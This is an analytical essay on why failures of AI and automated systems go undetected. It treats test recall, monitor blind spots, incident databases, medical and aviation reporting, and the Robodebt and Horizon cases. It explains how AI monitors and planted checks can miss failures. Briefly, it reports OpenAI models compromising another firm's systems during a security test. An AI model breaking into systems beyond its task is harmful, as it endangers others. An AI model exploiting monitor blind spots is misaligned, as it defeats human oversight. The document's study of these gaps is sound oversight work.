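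*Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals* (McWilliams and Martz, 1981) models standby safety systems at nuclear plants, with a constant chance that a test misses a failure. The paper takes 1% as a typical value and finds that raising it made little difference to the best availability a plant could achieve. The chance that staff would leave a working system switched off or broken after a test mattered much more. This is reassuring for tests that rarely miss, but a test with d = 0.2 misses 80% of the time, and the delay before it detects a failure is nine times as long as with a perfect test.

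### Failures that a test never finds

The formula also assumes that a second test has an independent chance of finding what the first one missed. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes a case where this is false. A plant relies on a valve that must close in an emergency, and engineers can test it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the valve is in a failed state 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months, in which engineers move the valve part of the way, cuts this to 1.5%. The partial test finds a stuck valve but not one that fails to close completely, so even if engineers ran it every hour, the figure would never fall below 1.4%.

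A test that finds 20% of failures might have a 20% chance of finding each one, or it might always find one type of failure in five and never find the other four. If the test is run monthly, the mean delay before discovery is 135 days in the first case. In the second, it is 15 days for the type the test can find and unlimited for the rest. The first test would give the same recall in both cases, but an analyst could tell them apart by repeating it, since in the second case the repeats would find nothing new.

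Many AI tests are probably closer to the second case. A developer who runs the same fixed questions on an unchanged model every week is largely repeating one test. *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure* (Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, 2019) adds that an inspection can arguably never reproduce the exact conditions of a real emergency. Its example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the backup power systems would have passed regular tests, but none could supply power when the flood came.

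The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) illustrates how much imperfect testing matters, even for well-understood equipment, with the example of a shutdown system made up of pressure sensors, a controller and valves. With perfect yearly tests, the system would reduce risk by a factor of 717. If the tests reveal only 85% of the undetected failures in the valves, 90% in the sensors and 98% in the controller, the factor drops to 295.

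### One flaw in every copy

Engineers often install several identical parts so that one failure does no harm. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors in a system that works as long as two of them do. Each has one undetected failure per million hours, and engineers test all three once a year. If the sensors fail independently, the system is in a failed state about 0.008% of the time. If 10% of failures affect all three sensors at once, the figure rises to 0.05%, and these shared failures account for about 87% of that time. If all failures were shared, the figure would be 0.44%, the same as with a single sensor.

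Copies of an AI model are close to that last case, because they share weights and therefore flaws from training. Asking three copies to check each other's work may catch random slips, but it will do little about a mistake the model makes consistently.

One advantage of copies is that they repeat the same flaw in front of different people, and each time someone may notice and report it.

### The chance that a failure reaches an investigator

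Suppose that users notice 20% of the failures of some AI system and connect half of those with the AI. They report 10% of the failures they have connected, and the developer investigates half of the reports. These numbers are only illustrative, though researchers have measured under-reporting in other fields. The chance that a given failure gets through the first four steps of the correction chain is

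0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or one in 200. This sounds hopeless, but the developer needs to investigate only one case to learn about the flaw. If the same failure happens 1,000 times and each case is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%.

It takes 200 cases, on average, for one report to get through, so the wait depends on how often the failure occurs. A flaw that harms 12,000 ChatGPT users a week would produce 200 cases in under three hours. A specialised hospital program that fails once a week would take almost four years. Spontaneous reporting therefore works best for common failures in popular products, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

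Repetition doesn't help if the chance of noticing a failure is zero, because the product is zero however many cases there are. An average can hide this. Suppose that users always notice one type of failure in five and never notice the other four, so they notice 20% overall. After 1,000 cases of each type, the noticeable type has almost certainly reached an investigator, while the other four have no chance of doing so. The developer will therefore learn about 20% of the types, although a calculation from the averages would give 99%.

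Wildavsky's optimism makes sense for failures that someone has a fair chance of noticing each time they occur, while Wentworth worries about failures that people have almost no chance of noticing.

Active monitoring can raise the chance above zero without relying on users to connect the failure with the AI and report it. Suppose a developer reviews one conversation in 10,000 at random, recognises 20% of the failures in that sample and investigates half of those. With 12,000 failures a week, an investigation would begin about every eight weeks, even if no user complained. But if each user had just one conversation a week, the developer would have to review 120,000 conversations a week, which an automated monitor could do but a small staff could not.

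### Random checks that find nothing

All these calculations require a value for d or for the number of undetected failures, which can be estimated but not counted directly.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This limit is the highest risk p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Since the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

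If a developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, that rate would mean 1.2 million failures a week. To lower the upper limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need to check 300,000 conversations and find no failures.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of them, n checks are worth only n × d, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). At d = 0.2, 3,000 clean checks show only that the rate is probably below one in 200. If fluent wrong answers fool reviewers as easily as they fool users, a clean record is almost no evidence that such failures are rare.

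Frequent updates are also a problem. If the 3,000 checks covered six successive versions of a model equally, only 500 apply to the current one, and the limit for that version is one in 167. An update is the most likely source of a new failure, which weakens any argument by the developer that the versions are similar enough to pool their checks.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule, already pessimistic, becomes more so when someone combines several probabilities. Suppose 3,000 checks find none of ten types of failure. The rule gives a limit of one in 1,000 for each type, and these add up to one in 100. But the checks found no failures of any type, so applying the rule to all ten together gives a limit of only one in 1,000.

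*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about the risk, and being candid about the uncertainty rather than deliberately cautious. If an earlier version of a model failed 10 times in 10,000 conversations and the new one has not failed in 3,000, pooling the two gives a failure rate of about one in 1,300, which is a better estimate than zero if the old version is a good guide to the new one.

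### Comparing two sources

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a third of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of failures.

Suppose users report 60 distinct failures in a system, a monitor finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 60 failures that users reported, a recall of one third. If its recall is about the same for all failures, there are about 50 × 3 = 150 failures in total. The two lists together contain 90 different failures, which leaves about 60 that neither source found.

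The method assumes that the two sources find failures independently, which is often untrue for AI failures. Suppose a system has 300 failures, of which 100 are conspicuous and 200 are hard to see. Users and the monitor each find half of the conspicuous failures and none of the others. Each list then has 50 failures, and about 25 are on both. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is the number of conspicuous failures. It omits the other 200, and the large overlap makes the monitoring look better than it is.

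The estimate can also be too high. If users complain mostly about tone while a monitor looks for security problems, the lists will hardly overlap, even if each is nearly complete for its own kind of failure. An update between the two counts has a similar effect because it removes some failures and adds others. Analysts also have to decide when two reports describe the same failure, which can be hard because two different wrong answers may share a cause.

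For AI, the most useful second source finds failures in a different way from the first. Comparing a program's summaries with the original medical records would be a better check on user complaints than another survey of users. If both sources still miss the same failures, the estimate is too low, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

### Planting known failures

A developer can also measure recall directly by planting failures and counting how many the monitor finds. Suppose the developer hides 100 faulty transcripts among real ones and the monitor flags 60, for an estimated recall of 60%. If it also flagged 30 genuine failures, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 in all, and it missed about 20. Putting d = 0.6 into the delay formula gives a mean delay of 35 days for a monthly check.

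Planting more failures gives a more precise estimate of recall. If 60 of 100 planted failures are found, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 50% to 70%. If 6 of 10 are found, it runs from 26% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use.

Planting more failures does not help if they are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the monitor finds 60% of planted failures but only 10% of genuine ones. From the 30 genuine failures it flagged, developers would estimate that it missed 20, when it actually missed 270. OpenAI's replay of earlier misbehaviour has this weakness. Developers can plant subtler failures, such as cases that came to light only by accident, but they can't know how closely these resemble the ones that nobody has found.

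Testers also cannot plant a type of failure that nobody has thought of. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (2022) argues that engineers cannot calculate probabilities that depend on undiscovered ways for a protective system to fail, and that they may discover one only when investigating the catastrophe it caused. Random checks are somewhat better in this respect, because a reviewer who reads real conversations can come across an unexpected failure, but the reviewer still has to recognise it as one.

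## What reporting systems capture in medicine, aviation and AI

To find out how much a reporting system misses, researchers need a count that does not depend on reports. Medicine can supply one because medical staff keep records such as notes, prescriptions and test results. Someone not involved in a patient's care can later search these records, count the harm and check how much of it staff reported. Nobody has a similar count for most uses of AI, so the medical figures are a useful guide to what happens when safety depends on people choosing to report.

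### Drug reactions

Regulators in many countries rely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected reactions to medicines. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, used 37 studies to compare these reports with more intensive counts of the same reactions. In the median study, health workers failed to report 94% of the reactions in the intensive count. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

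Even a very serious reaction may not lead to a report. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare and often fatal reaction that makes large areas of skin peel away, so a doctor could hardly overlook it. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of hospital practice, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years in which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian centre where staff had reported 71.6% of cases among 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Local habits may therefore matter a good deal, although a hospital that studies its own reporting is probably better at reporting than most.

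Some reports are missing because nobody recognised the reaction. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have reported one if they had ever recognised it. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only 39 said they always did. The survey couldn't measure how many reactions the 43 had overlooked, because they would not know.

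Spontaneous reporting can still detect rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials may not reveal, according to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review. A low reporting rate does the most damage when the harm also has a common alternative explanation. If a drug harms 1,000 people and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator receives 60 reports. Sixty cases of peeling skin would stand out, but 60 heart attacks among elderly patients might not, because many elderly people have heart attacks anyway.

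### Harm in hospitals

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made a similar comparison for hospitals. It had already identified harmful events in a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients (Medicare is public insurance mainly for older Americans) who left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) estimates that the reporting systems captured 14% of them.

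Levy (2012) notes in *Tracking Adverse Events* that all 189 hospitals in the sample had a reporting system and that administrators relied heavily on it to identify problems. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, a trade-press account of the study, staff did not consider 61% of all events reportable. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but did not report this time. Staff reported only two of the 18 most serious events, those that led to death or permanent disability.

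Of the 40 reported events that Levy lists, 28 led to investigations and five to changes in policy. If these proportions held generally and 14% of harmful events were reported, 1,000 harmful events would produce 140 reports, 98 investigations and about 18 policy changes. By far the largest loss would be the 860 events that were never reported. One policy change can prevent many later events, so the 2% of events that led to one may understate how much hospitals learned from their failures.

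State reporting requirements did not recover what the hospitals had missed. Some American states require hospitals to report certain events, and an estimated 60% of the harmful events happened in those states. Only about 12% met the states' criteria, and hospitals reported 1%, according to a later article by HealthExec. Most of the events that hospitals did not report to the states were also missing from the hospitals' own systems, and a legal duty to report can't do much about failures that an organisation has not recognised.

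HHS OIG later repeated the exercise with a newer set of harmful events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports a much higher capture rate than the earlier 14%, but it counts events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports. Staff may have become better at reporting, or hospitals may have become better at finding harm that staff do not report, but the two totals are not enough to tell which.

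Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting harm to patients in a 2011 study of 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Voluntary reports had identified four harmful events. An automated search of billing codes found 35. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool found 354. They searched each record for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, then read the surrounding notes to see whether the patient had been harmed.

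The trigger method is a form of active monitoring. It finds an event even if the staff on duty thought nothing of it, as long as they wrote down the clue. It will miss a wrong diagnosis that nobody questioned, because the record will describe treatment for the wrong disease. The 14% in the HHS OIG study has the same limitation, because its denominator is the harm that reviewers could find. If they missed some, hospitals captured less than 14% of the total.

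### Pilots' reports and flight recordings

Aviation combines voluntary reports with automatic recording. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system, so pilots can report errors without going to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

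The reporter also receives limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation on record can't use it. Immunity removes part of the fear of blame that Drupsteen-Sint's focus groups described, and gives pilots who make mistakes a selfish reason to report them.

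ASRS depends on people noticing problems. If a crew lands slightly too fast and thinks the landing was normal, nobody will write a report. Airlines find many such events through flight-data monitoring. Equipment on the aircraft records its speed, height, angle and many other measurements, and software later searches the recordings for values outside set limits. The software can flag a steep descent or a hard landing whether or not the crew noticed it, and it can check uneventful flights as well as bad ones.

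The recordings also have gaps. They may show that an aircraft descended too early without showing that the pilot misheard an instruction, and the software will not flag a dangerous situation in which every measured value stayed within its limits. A pilot's report can describe a confusing chart, a tired colleague or two runways that are easy to mix up. Airlines therefore learn more from using both sources, since the report may explain why the aircraft did what the recording shows.

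Only the recordings give a reasonable estimate of how often something happens. An airline knows how many flights it has monitored, so it can calculate the share with a hard landing. ASRS reports are voluntary, and the offer of immunity probably attracts more reports of rule-breaking than of other hazards. Twice as many reports about one airport could mean twice as much danger, more traffic or a local campaign to encourage reporting.

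An AI agent's transcript is somewhat like a flight recording, because a monitor can search it without waiting for a complaint. However, engineers can set a numerical limit in advance for a hard landing, while nobody can set one that separates a correct medical summary from a fluent one that omits a drug.

### AI in medical devices

Medicine already has a reporting system that covers some medical devices that use AI, for example to find suspicious areas in a scan. Device manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database.

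In a 2024 study, Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (about 25%) described a problem that might have involved the AI, and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The other 173 appeared to concern something else, since a device that contains AI can also have a faulty cable or a cracked case.

So attribution was difficult even where the investigators knew the product, the manufacturer had a duty to report and the database existed to collect such cases. These figures cover only reports that reached the FDA, and they don't show how many errors the devices made. If an AI system wrongly marks a scan as clear and the doctor accepts the result, the doctor has no reason to report an error, at least until the patient becomes ill.

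### Databases built from the news

AI in general lacks even this level of reporting. When the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed a national database of AI incidents in December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) pointed out that the American government already had ways to track failures in aviation and medical devices. Researchers who study AI incidents mostly use public databases that rely on news reports.

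*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the best-known AI incident databases work. The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers who submit mainly news articles, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors decide what qualifies. At the time of the study, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most had read about an incident and passed it on, though some used keyword alerts to find cases.

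The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It automatically collects clusters of related news articles, and AI models sort them into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents, and unrelated stories. Because the monitor processes four days of news at a time, it may record a second incident if a newspaper returns to a story a month later. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

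When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID contained 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two probably draw on many of the same news stories, so most of the difference in incident counts must come from how they define, find and merge cases. The counts therefore don't show what share of all AI incidents either database captures.

Entry dates in these databases can also mislead. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added to the AIID between February and April 2026, but cautions that some of them happened outside those months. A rise in new entries may mean that editors have been catching up on older incidents.

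### Six filters between a failure and a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event has to pass six filters to appear in a public database:

1. Detection: the harm happens in a way that someone can detect.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it.
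5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

As in the correction chain, the chances multiply. Suppose that one type of failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance. The first type has a 53% chance of passing all six filters, and the second has a 1.6% chance. If the two types were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many examples of the first. Someone who used the database to decide which problem to fix would almost ignore the second.

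Reporting systems capture harm fairly easily when it is sudden, dramatic, clearly linked to AI and suffered by an English-speaking consumer. One example is a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media, and GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025 had most of the same features. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

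Events in the summer of 2026 showed how many AI incidents can go undisclosed. OpenAI's models compromised the systems of another AI company during a security test. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents had broken into. Before that summer, an analyst might have concluded from the few published cases that such incidents were rare.

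Matias and Zhang worry more about agents run outside the largest companies. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and people can run some capable models on their own computers. OpenAI could search its own records after the break-in, but no single company holds the records of agents running on thousands of private machines.

### Counts, use and danger

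A database count depends on three things: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm, and how likely a harmful event is to get into the database. In symbols, the expected number of entries is

N = E × h × r,

where E is the amount of use, h is the harm per unit of use and r is the chance that a harmful event produces an entry. If N doubles, the system may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used it twice as much, or newspapers may have become twice as interested.

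Self-driving cars are an unusually good test because American rules require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly damage to property. But they estimate that the cars also drove much farther, about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.4.

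The mileage for 2025 is a rough figure, based partly on two estimates of the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. The lower estimate, 49%, gives a rate of about 4.4 incidents per million miles, and the higher, 68%, gives about 7.5. Both rates are below 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds under either estimate. It would not hold if companies had become much less likely to report crashes, though crashes are hard to hide.

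### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on a harm that is much easier to miss. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support.

An AI model searched the AIID for matching entries and found two for 2024, both individual suicides, to which it assigned a harm count of two. For 2025 it found 12 entries, with an estimated harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, these counts mean the problem grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

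Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The remaining ten entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI. Mengesha and colleagues do not say how much each of the two large entries contributed to the total. A count of users with suicidal thoughts is also a poor measure of harm by chatbots, since many of those users may have received good answers.

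The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Because neither database could supply a realistic total, Mengesha and colleagues built one from other data. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users who live in the United States.
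2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot and to both years.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for several versions of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, the researchers estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
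4. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesirable replies.

The yearly totals, with the implied share of conversations that went badly, are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with an undesirable reply | 60% | 33% |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

On these figures, total harm rose by two-thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. This is much more informative than a jump from two database entries to 12, but it depends heavily on OpenAI. The 0.15% is held constant, so the growth in conversations comes entirely from estimates of how many people used chatbots. OpenAI's tests of its own models are the only source for the fall in risk.

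Other companies may not have improved as much. If they handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and 60% of their replies remained undesirable all year, the overall share would be about 44% instead of 33%, and the number of bad conversations about 5.3 million instead of 4 million. The risk per conversation would still have fallen, but only by about a quarter.

The totals might also be too high, because OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, and models may do better in ordinary ones. But models can get worse over very long conversations. Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the numbers of conversations. With those margins, they estimate only a 59% probability that use rose while risk per conversation fell.

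They conclude that reports of individual incidents are unsuitable for tracking a harm this private and diffuse, and that researchers need surveys and data from the companies. This seems right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the numbers companies choose to publish about their own products. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini.

### AI incidents in company filings

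Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of these passages were generic.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies also disclosed things that had already gone wrong. They tried to match each of 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 with an American listed company that had developed or used the system. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports over the following 12 months.

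Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were recognisable in the filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without clearly identifying the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings discussed a similar technology or a similar harm in general terms, but they matched both for only 84 of these. The researchers found nothing relevant for the other 22.

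To check for overlooked disclosures, they read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure, and found none that the search had missed. Because a sample can't rule out misses among the rest, they put the upper limit for the share of the 300 missed at about 7%. Even at that limit, roughly nine in ten incidents would still be absent from the filings.

The incidents that companies disclosed had usually cost a lot of money or reached the legal system. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies specifically disclosed none of the sample's 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of its 57 errors by generative AI.

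This does not show that companies broke the law or concealed anything. They write these filings for investors and can leave out events too small to affect an investor's decision. All 307 incidents were already public, and companies may have discussed them on their websites or in press releases, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 78% of the sample, and the study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies.

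The study shows that company filings are almost useless as a list of AI failures. It probably overstates how often companies disclose failures, at least minor ones, because a company has even less reason to mention a failure that no journalist has discovered. But the sample contains no such failures, so the study can't confirm this.

### Incidents that triggered no alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) looks at how people discover AI failures. It covers 50 incidents, 36 of them from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files and companies' own accounts. Bajaj constructed the other 14 from patterns in anonymised business cases and excluded them from the main result. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert had gone off and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

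None of the four infrastructure failures, such as a service going down, was silent. Ordinary monitoring detects these failures well because it measures whether a system responds and how quickly, but it does not measure whether the response is right. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, as were four of the 10 that arose where a model connects to other software.

The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of the tests or monitors themselves, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the result is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone labelled how each incident came to light. A second expert checked 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but checked only the type of failure. The dataset also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was conventional software rather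 than AI.

The label "silent" also covers some failures that users noticed fairly quickly. In March 2023, about a week after the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 began to change, developers using it complained about the change on a forum. Bajaj counts this failure as silent because no alert went off. The 19 cases are therefore evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, but fewer of them would be evidence of failures that nobody notices in normal use.

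The way incidents become public distorts the figure further, and could do so in either direction. If an alert goes off and engineers fix the fault within an hour, the case may never reach a court or a newspaper, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. Failures that nobody discovers can't appear in the dataset, which makes silent failures look rarer. Readers can't tell from the public record whether the 19 silent cases came from a total of 40 such failures or 4,000.

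## Cases of automated systems whose errors went unnoticed

Unlike a count of silent incidents, case histories can show where the correction process failed in each one, especially when an inquiry or audit has reconstructed the events. Three of the best-known cases, from Michigan, Australia and Britain, involved conventional software that applied fixed rules to thousands of people, not machine learning. They still matter for AI because the wrong results looked like ordinary official decisions, and the people harmed often complained for years before anyone with authority believed them.

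### Fraud accusations in Michigan

From 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and which claimants had committed fraud. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), innocent people faced fraud accusations and fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

The people wrongly accused noticed the errors first, since they knew they had not committed fraud, but they had trouble showing where the mistake lay. In autumn 2015, about two years after it began relying on MiDAS's findings, the agency promised that employees would start double-checking them. The state's Auditor General found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing someone. FOX 17 had been reporting on the system's flaws for about a year by then.

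Later reviews reversed many of the findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 fraud cases decided between 2013 and 2015. Staff reversed about 47.5% of the cases they had reviewed so far that year. The agency also reviewed some 22,000 accusations that MiDAS had produced with no human involvement, and reversed 93% of them.

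A later audit found that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had set fraud penalties too low 49.4% of the time over 20 months and may have failed to impose another $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors blamed incorrect programming of the fraud software. People have little reason to report a penalty that is too small, so this error could easily have lasted until an auditor checked the calculations. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) describes its plan to replace the old technology.

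### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If this average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence that the report was correct. Anyone who could not supply it received a demand for repayment.

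Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. They had no income in the 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging their earnings over the whole year would assign A$1,000 to each of those fortnights, so a truthful claimant would seem to have hidden A$13,000. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips several years old to clear themselves.

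Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, had advice that averaging might not comply with social security law. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared.

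By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and perhaps unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

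The complaints had therefore prompted an investigation, but it reached the wrong conclusion. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says the inquiry found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. It also lists the Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard benefit appeals among the institutions that did nothing effective to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that advocates had pointed out for years that the scheme was unlawful, and that government often ignored them.

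In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging used in Robodebt broke the law. The scheme ended that November, having raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled every debt based on averaging and apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

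Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aimed to get warnings to people who could act on them. The commission recommended that front-line staff have a way to give feedback and that senior staff spend some time in front-line jobs. It also wanted officials to tell department heads about important tribunal rulings, and public servants to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Finally, it suggested a body to audit automated decisions, which could find errors that nobody had reported. But an auditor who relied on the department's account of the law could have made the same mistake as the Ombudsman.

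### The Post Office's Horizon software

The British Post Office began using an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold. Faults in the software made it report shortfalls at branches that had lost no money. The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay the difference and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Bajaj writes that more than 700 were wrongly prosecuted, and that people logged, audited and acted on Horizon's figures as if they were true.

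An ordinary audit could make things worse by seeming to confirm a theft that had not happened. An auditor would count the cash in a branch and compare it with Horizon's balance. The two would disagree whether someone had stolen money or the balance was wrong, and the auditor could not tell which without checking the balance against some other record.

Sub-postmasters reported unexplained shortfalls from the early years, but each complaint could look like one person's excuse. Engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept records of known errors, but sub-postmasters could not see those records. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly without evidence to the contrary, and defendants had little access to such evidence. In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters sued together, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most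 of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The victims of Horizon, Robodebt and the false accusations in Michigan had noticed a problem, but the institutions disbelieved them. Better error detection would have done little good unless someone independent could see the records and order a correction. The low penalties in Michigan needed active monitoring because nobody was complaining about them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

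Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a fairly simple statistical model built from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

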